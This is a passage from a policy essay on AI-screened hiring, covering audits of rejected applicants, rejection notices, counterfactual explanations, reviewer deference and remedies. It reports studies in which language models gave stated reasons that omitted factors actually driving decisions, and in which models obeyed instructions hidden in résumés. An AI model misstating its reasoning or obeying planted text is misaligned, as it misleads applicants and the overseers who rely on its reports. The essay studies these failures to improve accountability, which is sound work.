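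The check directly helps the 12 people it finds if the employer restores their applications while the job is open. The rest of the estimated 120 stay rejected unless the 12 have something in common. If nine of them sent two-column CVs, the employer has found the parser fault and can rescore every two-column CV in the pool, including those from people who never complained and weren't in the reviewed sample.

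"Qualified" here means only that a recruiter thought so after reading a file. Interviewing the 12 would give better evidence, and hiring a few would give better still. Hiring them would also provide some information about how people below the cutoff perform, which the employer otherwise wouldn't get.

The same check can cover the 140 applicants whose applications nobody opened. They all passed the cutoff, so recruiters will probably find many of them qualified. The employer also learns whether the applicants at rank 150 are noticeably weaker than those at rank 50. If they aren't, it has no good reason to start reading from the top of the ranking.

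### Privacy, cost and legal exposure

Keeping detailed records on rejected applicants creates a privacy risk. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership objected in *Response by the CIPL to the CCRC's Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2024) that California's draft rules would cover any data used to develop or apply a screening system. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) asked for reasonable retention duties. The final rules are narrower and cover development data only where somebody built or customised the system for a particular employer. They still require companies to keep rejected applicants' CVs for four years, during which hackers could steal them.

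Most of the risk comes from the CV, which the employer has anyway, and little from the score, rank and version number. An employer outside California could therefore delete the CV and extracted fields sooner and keep the numbers longer. It could also keep a fingerprint of the CV, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the applicant complained and sent her own copy, a matching code would prove it was the same file. But she would lose the original extracted fields, so this works only after the deadline for complaints about parsing.

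Testing for bias raises a different privacy problem, because it can require data on race or health that European law protects closely. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the AI Act's new Article 4a lets vendors of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but doesn't require them to run the tests. Some tests don't need the data, such as replacing every name with the same neutral one. An employer does need to know people's race or sex to calculate impact ratios, and California requires employers to collect these details separately from the application and not to base decisions on them.

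The records take up little storage. A thousand CVs of 300 kilobytes each fill 300 megabytes, and a saved ranking is a short table. Extra scoring requires more computing. Barach's test doubles the number of scoring runs, and running a language model five times on each of 1,000 files adds 4,000 runs. Limiting the repeats to 60 applicants near the cutoff would reduce that to 240.

The main burden is the time people spend reviewing files. At five minutes a file, the random check of 80 takes nearly seven hours. If the system deferred applicants at the same rate as Alsayed's strictest version, about 15%, reviewing the additional 150 files would take more than twelve hours. That is a lot for one vacancy, so a small employer might reasonably run the random check once a year and flag only parsing failures and near misses. The checks are more worthwhile for an employer that fills the same job every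 month, because finding a fault once can spare applicants in every later round.

Employers' lawyers are likely to worry most about legal exposure. A log showing that 12 of 80 rejected applicants were qualified would help a claimant. But the same log can protect an employer if it shows that the software never scored the claimant, or that a recruiter read her application and gave a sound reason for declining it. In California, a court may also consider "the lack of evidence" of anti-bias testing, the quality of any tests, and how the employer responded to the results. An employer there gains little by not checking for bias, and is worse off if it ignores a problem it finds than if it fixes it.

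The lawyers have a better case under the federal rule, which penalizes an employer for destroying a record but not for failing to create one. A company therefore has less to hand over if it never saves its rankings. Voluntary standards are unlikely to change that. A law listing the minimum contents of these records, as the AI Act already does for biometric identification, would remove the advantage of not keeping them.

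## What to tell people who were not selected, and how to review their cases

A complete log helps a rejected applicant only if the employer tells her what is in it and someone can act on her reply. The usual email about other candidates being a closer match includes no information from the log and no contact who can act on her reply.

### What applicants want

In 2026 Wang and colleagues showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of invented hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have assess them. The systems differed in who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether the employer offered an explanation, a human assessment from the start, human review after a rejection, or an independent bias audit. The researchers combined these features at random so they could estimate how much each one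 changed the chance that people chose a system.

| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |
| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 points |
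| Human assessment from the start, on request | +12.9 points |
| A meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| An independent bias audit | +6.8 points |

The researchers tested whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes. If so, people should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need an appeal at a 30% error rate as at 10%, but the effect of offering one was only 0.1 points larger at the higher rate. The data are consistent with a difference of at most about 2 points in either direction.

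One explanation is that people want an appeal partly because it treats them with respect. But respondents may also have doubted that an appeal would work at an employer whose software made so many mistakes, and the experiment couldn't separate these explanations. The experiment also presented every feature as free of delay and effort, and its online panel doesn't represent all job seekers. Still, an employer that drops its appeals would probably lose just as much goodwill by doing so even if it also bought more accurate software.

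The survey is a poor guide to which procedures work. Respondents liked "AI screens first, human decides" almost as much as "AI suggests, human decides", although under the former no human sees the applications the software rejects. In the running example, the human decision would not help the 800 applicants below the cutoff.

Interviews give a better idea of how employers' silence affects applicants. Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people between June and September 2024 for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*. Participants described instant rejections and no way to reach a person who might consider their circumstances. One pasted job descriptions into a word-cloud generator to find the words employers used most, and another asked ChatGPT which keywords to use. A third participant refused to use AI at all, hoping employers would do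 the same. This participant feared that software would reject everyone who answered that they don't drive, when a recruiter might have called them anyway.

These people were guessing how the software worked, and some may have guessed wrong. An employer that explains nothing leaves applicants to spend hours adapting to rules that might not exist.

Imteyaz and colleagues recommend showing applicants where AI screens them and what stage they have reached, and making a human easy to contact. They also recommend letting applicants preview how the software reads their résumé before they submit it. For the applicant whose résumé the parser garbled, a preview would be better than any notice after the rejection, because she could restore her longest job before the software scored her. A preview should also take little extra work to provide, since the parser already produces the fields. It helps only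 if she checks those fields, and a blind applicant needs a version that works with her screen reader.

### What the notice should contain

An employer should write to everyone it turns down, without waiting for a request, and include five things:

| What to state | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| That software assessed her, and which product | Recognise the same product at other employers |
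| The stage she reached, and whether a person read her application | Know whether to ask for a correction or for a first reading |
| The data the software used | Spot mistakes |
| The main reasons for the result | Decide whether a challenge is worthwhile |
| How to challenge it, by when, and who will review it | Reply while the job is still open |

For the applicant with the garbled CV, it could be as short as this:

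> We used software to score your application. You scored 0.47 and we required 0.50, so no recruiter read your CV. The software recorded two jobs, both since 2020, and your length of experience lowered your score the most. If these details are wrong, or you want a person to look at your CV, you can reply by 14 March. A recruiter who can put you back in the process will answer by 18 March. We will not offer anyone the job before then.

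She would notice at once that her job from 2016 to 2020 was missing.

The 140 applicants who passed the cutoff but went unread need a different letter. The employer could tell one of them that she met the minimum score and ranked 112th, and that the recruiter opened the top 60 applications and found enough people to interview. That fully explains the outcome, though it has more to do with the other applicants than with her. Someone who failed a yes-or-no question should learn which one, because she may have ticked the wrong box. The 59 applicants whose applications a recruiter read and declined should learn that a person made the decision and whether that person saw a score.

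The usual rejection email misleads 940 people in the example. Telling them that nobody read their application avoids this, though it reads worse and an employer may feel it is unkind.

If a language model writes the letters, their quality may vary. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with two equally qualified applicants rejected by a system. One learns what kind of leadership experience he lacked and that he could try again, while the other gets a single curt sentence. An employer can avoid most of this variation by filling in one template from the log.

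### The smallest change that would have reached the cutoff

A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant a change that would have led to a different result. Usually she wants the smallest one. In symbols, if *x* is her application, *s* the scoring function and *c* the cutoff, the employer looks for an altered application *x*′ that

minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *s*(*x*′) ≥ *c*

where *d* measures how far apart the two applications are.

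Suppose a system gives 10 points for each year of experience and 5 for each skill that matches the job description, and the cutoff is 60. An applicant with four years of experience and three matching skills scores 10 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 55. The employer can tell her that one more matching skill would have been enough, because it would have raised her score to 60.

Another six months of experience would also have been enough. Whether this or the short course counts as the "smaller" change depends on how the employer chooses to define *d*. The course may be easier for one person, while another may already have a job that will give them the six months. The employer could tell applicants about both options.

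If she already has a fourth matching skill that the software missed, she has grounds for a challenge. If she doesn't, the answer is advice for next time, and it may go out of date. Suppose she learns the skill and applies again, but stronger applicants have raised the cutoff to 70. She now scores 60, ten points short. To pass this time, she would have needed three more skills than she started with, or one more year and one more skill.

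Advice about what would have changed the result will often go out of date where the cutoff depends on the other applicants, for example because the employer always passes the top 200. The employer should therefore limit the explanation to one round ("one more matching skill would have passed in March") and add the cutoffs from recent rounds. If those were 60, 65 and 70, the applicant can see that one more skill may not be enough next time. The advice can also go out of date when a vendor replaces its scoring model, even if the cutoff stays the same.

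For the 140, the effective cutoff is the score of the last application the recruiter opened, which nobody knows until the recruiter stops reading. The employer can then work out what would have got an application opened, but it can't promise that the same score will be enough next time.

### Why a language model's reasons may be wrong

With a points formula, the employer can see the reasons for a rejection in how the score was calculated. Many newer systems use a language model to assess the CV, and the same model writes the explanation of its assessment. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that didn't. Experiments have found both kinds.

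In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested models on matched pairs of cases and, when the decision changed within a pair, checked whether the model's written reasoning cited the detail that differed. In a test of 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence described them as belonging to a minority religion. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion as a reason.

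In one such pair, the model rejected one application, citing its debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, citing strengths that outweighed the same ratio. A rejected applicant who received the first explanation would have no reason to doubt it, because she could check the ratio and find it correct. But the ratio was the same in both versions, so it can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

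The hiring tests, on 1,336 pairings of a résumé and a job, showed similar effects. Where models left sex or race out of their reasoning, they favoured women and candidates whose résumés suggested they were Black by roughly 3 to 5 points. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The models also cited many of the factors the researchers tested, so their reasoning has some value. But an applicant who sees only one explanation can't tell whether it leaves something out.

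The gaps can be larger under realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models details of a real company's culture, or told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% by race or sex, again in favour of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt warned against bias. The models gave neutral-sounding justifications, with no sign of the bias in their written reasoning.

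An unsound reason is easier to catch, at least when it concerns something missing. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models answer questions by choosing among several profiles and say what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact the model said was missing. These were quiz questions about films and people, so the rate in hiring may be quite different. But employers can run the same check. If a rejection mentions missing SQL experience, for example, they can search the CV for SQL.

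Rastogi then added the missing fact to see whether the model would change its choice. In only one of three versions of the experiment did the fact shift the choice significantly more than an irrelevant sentence in the same profile. This suggests that the stated reason sometimes affects the result but may at other times be little more than a plausible sentence.

A checklist of qualifications needs checking just as a paragraph of reasoning does, even though it looks more trustworthy. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) deleted required qualifications from résumés and asked four models to mark each requirement as present, absent or unclear. The best model detected 87% of the deletions and the worst 26%. All four reliably detected preferred qualifications that the researchers had added. In this test, the models therefore mostly erred by crediting applicants with qualifications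 they lacked. This harms the applicant concerned less than missing a real qualification would, but it can push a better-qualified applicant below the cutoff.

An employer also can't safely ask the model what would have had to be different for a person to be selected. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on predictions about income, house prices and heart disease, then asked what would have had to differ for the opposite prediction. The suggested changes nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time when asked to get a house over a price threshold. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models suggested smaller changes, but these mostly failed to change the prediction. On the income data, the share that succeeded fell from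 97% to 36%.

If hiring models behave similarly, an applicant could be told to gain ten years of experience and every listed skill, or to take a short course that would still leave her below the cutoff.

### What to give applicants instead

The employer can find the counterfactual by changing one field, running the scoring system again and checking whether the result changes. If it restores the job missing from the garbled application and the applicant's score rises from 0.47 to 0.53, it knows that the parsing error decided her case, whatever the model wrote about her. If the model's scores vary between runs, the employer should run each version several times and compare the averages.

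Rescoring also avoids a mistake that explanations often invite, treating the largest contributor to a score as the cause of the decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* measured how much of each score came from sex, race or age, and tried to use this to identify the decisions those traits had changed. The method did worse than guessing, scoring 0.265 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A trait can greatly lower the score of someone so far below the cutoff that she would be rejected anyway, while a small reduction can be enough to reject someone near the cutoff.

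In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes giving applicants a right to change inputs of their choice and see whether the outcome changes, without seeing the model itself. He argues that a person who is told her score understands the decision but can't verify it, try alternatives or produce evidence against it. Under his proposal, an applicant could check what happens if she reformats her CV in one column, removes her graduation year or fills the gap in her employment.

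Stewart supports this with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. He rightly cautions that the cases don't show that access causes success. Only 11 cases without access had ended, and he coded all the cases himself. In borderline cases he recorded "no access" when the claimants' allegations stayed general, but people with weak claims would also make general allegations. Fairness is a better argument for the right than these numbers.

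A good explanation would therefore contain the fields the software extracted, the score and cutoff, the relevant passages from the CV, and one or two changes that the employer has tested. If a language model's comments played a part, the employer can disclose them too, labelled as the model's. They are relevant simply because the recruiter may have read them.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Employers and vendors object that people will exploit what they learn. An applicant who could run her own tests on the points formula would need only two to learn both weights. Adding a year raises her score from 55 to 65, and adding a skill instead raises it from 55 to 60. A complicated model would take far more tests, but thousands of applicants could pool their results.

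A vendor can limit what tests reveal about its model without refusing all of them. The employer's reviewer could run the tests, allow perhaps three per applicant, and restrict them to changes that bear on the applicant's complaint. Stewart suggests licensed representatives as intermediaries where the stakes are high. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the most useful part of the notice, the list of jobs the software extracted from the applicant's CV, because that list reveals almost nothing about the model.

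Gaming is a real problem, but secrecy hasn't prevented it. The job seekers whom Imteyaz and colleagues interviewed were already collecting keywords. Some methods don't even require knowing the criteria. Roy and colleagues placed instructions to the AI inside résumés, and three of the four models frequently followed them when the employer had added no safeguards. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models favor résumés they wrote over those written by people, even when the content is of equal quality. An applicant who knows which model an employer uses could gain an advantage by having it rewrite her résumé, without adding any new qualifications.

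That last result is only a weak argument against naming the product, or at least the underlying model, in the notice, since most applicants can try the three or four best-known models anyway.

The harm from disclosure depends on what the system rewards. If the employer reveals that it gives credit for a nursing licence, people without one gain little by lying, because the employer will ask to see it. If it reveals that the software counts how often "leadership" appears, applicants will use the word more often, but the score was already measuring the wrong thing.

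Challenges are easy to protect from abuse. A reviewer who corrects parsing errors can reject any correction that doesn't match the file the applicant originally uploaded, so nobody can use a challenge to add a job that wasn't in it.

### A review that can change the result

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, alongside its planned regulation of whole systems. They adapt the idea from due process, the principle that people should get notice and a hearing before or after an important decision. They compare four existing examples to see how such a right might work at scale when private organizations administer it: the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions, the American procedure for removing copyright-infringing material from websites, the American law on disputed credit card charges,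 and Europe's "right to be forgotten" by search engines.

These laws differ in how much of the procedure they specify. The GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision and leaves nearly everything else open, including how long they have and who hears the challenge. The law on card charges sets deadlines for both sides and lets the cardholder withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. An open-ended right can adapt to many kinds of decision, but the company fills in the details and has an interest in making the process inconvenient. For hiring, where the cases are much alike and the job will soon be filled, fixed deadlines seem clearly better. The equivalent of withholding payment is for the employer to make no offer until the reviews are finished.

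The laws also differ in whether they define what counts as a valid challenge. An employer has to decide whether its reviewer should ask if the software made a mistake or if the person should have an interview. The first question is quick to answer and treats everyone alike, but it doesn't help someone whose application the software read correctly and undervalued. The second would help her, but it gives people who complain a second chance that equally good candidates who stay quiet don't get.

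A reasonable compromise is to correct any mistake, rescore the application, and invite the applicant to interview if she is at least as good as the weakest person the recruiter has invited. The same comparison works for the 140, who can't point to a mistake but can fairly ask whether they are worse than the people who got interviews.

#### Reviewers who defer to the score

A reviewer who starts from the score may simply agree with it. Kaminski and Urban note that overconfidence in machines can also bias people against those who challenge the machines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions. The same source describes other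 studies in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

The same thing happens in hiring. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of people reviewing résumés. More thought seems to help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and fairer still when they deliberated more. But human review doesn't guarantee accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who intervene in a system's decisions can make them worse.

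How often reviewers defer to the software depends on the task, the time they have and how the software presents its result, so a figure from a courtroom experiment won't apply to recruiters. An employer can measure the effect on its own recruiters. Suppose it gives two groups of recruiters the same 100 files from people it knows to be qualified. One group sees no scores and passes 70 of the files. The other sees a false low score on each file and passes 40. The scores alone have changed the result for 30 of the 100 people. This difference is more informative than the rate at which recruiters agree with the software.

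The simplest protection is to hide the score at first. A review could run like this:

1. The reviewer, who took no part in the rejection, opens the original CV and the applicant's message, without the score.
2. She compares the CV with the job's requirements and records whether the applicant should advance, with a reason.
3. She then sees the score, the extracted fields and any comments by the model, and looks for the cause of any disagreement.
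4. If the applicant should advance, the reviewer puts her back in the process herself, without needing the hiring manager's permission.
5. She tells the applicant the result and the reason before the employer makes an offer.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists, among the known remedies, having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. It also suggests requiring them to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the software, since otherwise agreeing is always less work. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for complying with the AI Act, includes a check on whether more than one person oversees each case. Assigning two reviewers to every challenge would double the cost, but a second opinion on close cases would be affordable.

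Roy and colleagues add that a reviewer needs the source evidence, a defined task and the authority to act on the findings. They would also record corrections and exceptions separately. If the software missed a required certificate that an applicant has, reversing the decision is a correction, and the employer should look for similar errors. Choosing to interview someone who lacks the certificate is an exception, which isn't evidence about the software's accuracy.

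### What the reviews would cost

Suppose the employer in the running example sends notices to the 800 applicants below the cutoff, 5% of them challenge the result, and each review takes ten minutes:

800 × 0.05 × 10 minutes = 400 minutes, or 6 hours 40 minutes

Including the 140 unread applicants adds seven challenges and brings the total to 7 hours 50 minutes. If 15% of the 40 challengers below the cutoff turned out to be qualified, the recruiter would have six more people to consider for interview.

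The 5% challenge rate is an assumption. Employers told the ICO that candidates rarely contest rejections, but better notices should lead more people to do so, and applicants who already use AI to write applications can also use it to write challenges. If 20% of the 800 notices led to challenges, the reviews would take nearly 27 hours.

An employer can limit the time spent on reviews by having someone skim every rejected application instead. A recruiter could give all 800 a one-minute look in 13 hours 20 minutes. Ten-minute reviews would take the same time if 10% of those applicants challenged the result. If more than 10% did, skimming every application at the start would take less time and also help people who don't challenge the result. But a ten-minute review is more careful than a one-minute look, so the two aren't equally valuable.

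Very large employers would have more challenges to review. If an employer rejected 80,000 people and 5% of them challenged the decision, reviewing the 4,000 challenges would take about 667 hours. That is four months of work for one full-time reviewer, and all of it would fall in the few days before the job offer. But the employer also saves far more by not reading 80,000 applications, and it can afford a better form. The form could show each applicant the fields the software extracted from her file and let her mark what is missing. Software could check her corrections against the file and rescore her at once. A person would then need to review only the applicants who still fail and still object.

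Challenges can also save work. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that, in government systems, a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error and save money in the long run.

The harder problem is delay. If applicants get five working days to reply and the reviewer needs two more, the employer can't make an offer for at least seven working days after the notices go out. It can interview the people it has already chosen during that time, if it keeps a few interview slots free. A shop that needs somebody by Saturday can't wait that long, and showing applicants the extracted fields before they submit would help more than a review that comes too late.

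### When the job is gone

Some applicants will prove their case after someone else has started work. Dismissing the new employee would punish a person who did nothing wrong, so the remedy has to be something other than the job.

The closest substitute is a guaranteed interview for the next similar vacancy. It is worth a lot at an employer that hires for the same role every month, but very little at one that won't hire again for three years. A promise to "keep your details on file" is not a substitute, particularly if the file still contains the garbled fields.

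Correcting the data can matter more to an applicant than the lost vacancy. If a vendor stores and reuses her results, as pymetrics did for 330 days, she needs the vendor to correct or delete the faulty result and let her retake the test. The employer should also tell her in writing what went wrong. She can then show other employers that use the same software why an earlier score was unreliable, or ask the vendor to rescore applications that are still open.

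Money is a weak remedy for one person's lost chance at a job. In the running example, 200 people passed the cutoff for a single job. If we know nothing else about her, an applicant the software wrongly excluded lost roughly a 0.5% chance of being hired. If the job pays $60,000 a year, that chance is worth about $300 of the first year's pay, less than a lawyer charges for an hour or two. The sum would be much larger if she could show that she was the best candidate, but she would need the other applicants' records to show it. Discrimination claims are different because the law treats discrimination itself as a wrong, and an agency can sue for many people at once, as the EEOC did for the applicants to iTutorGroup.

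When one person's challenge succeeds, the employer should also check whether the same error affected people who didn't challenge their rejections. If the CV parser was at fault, the employer should rescore the affected CVs from recent rounds as well, and write to those who would have passed, because they would not otherwise learn that a mistake caused their rejection.
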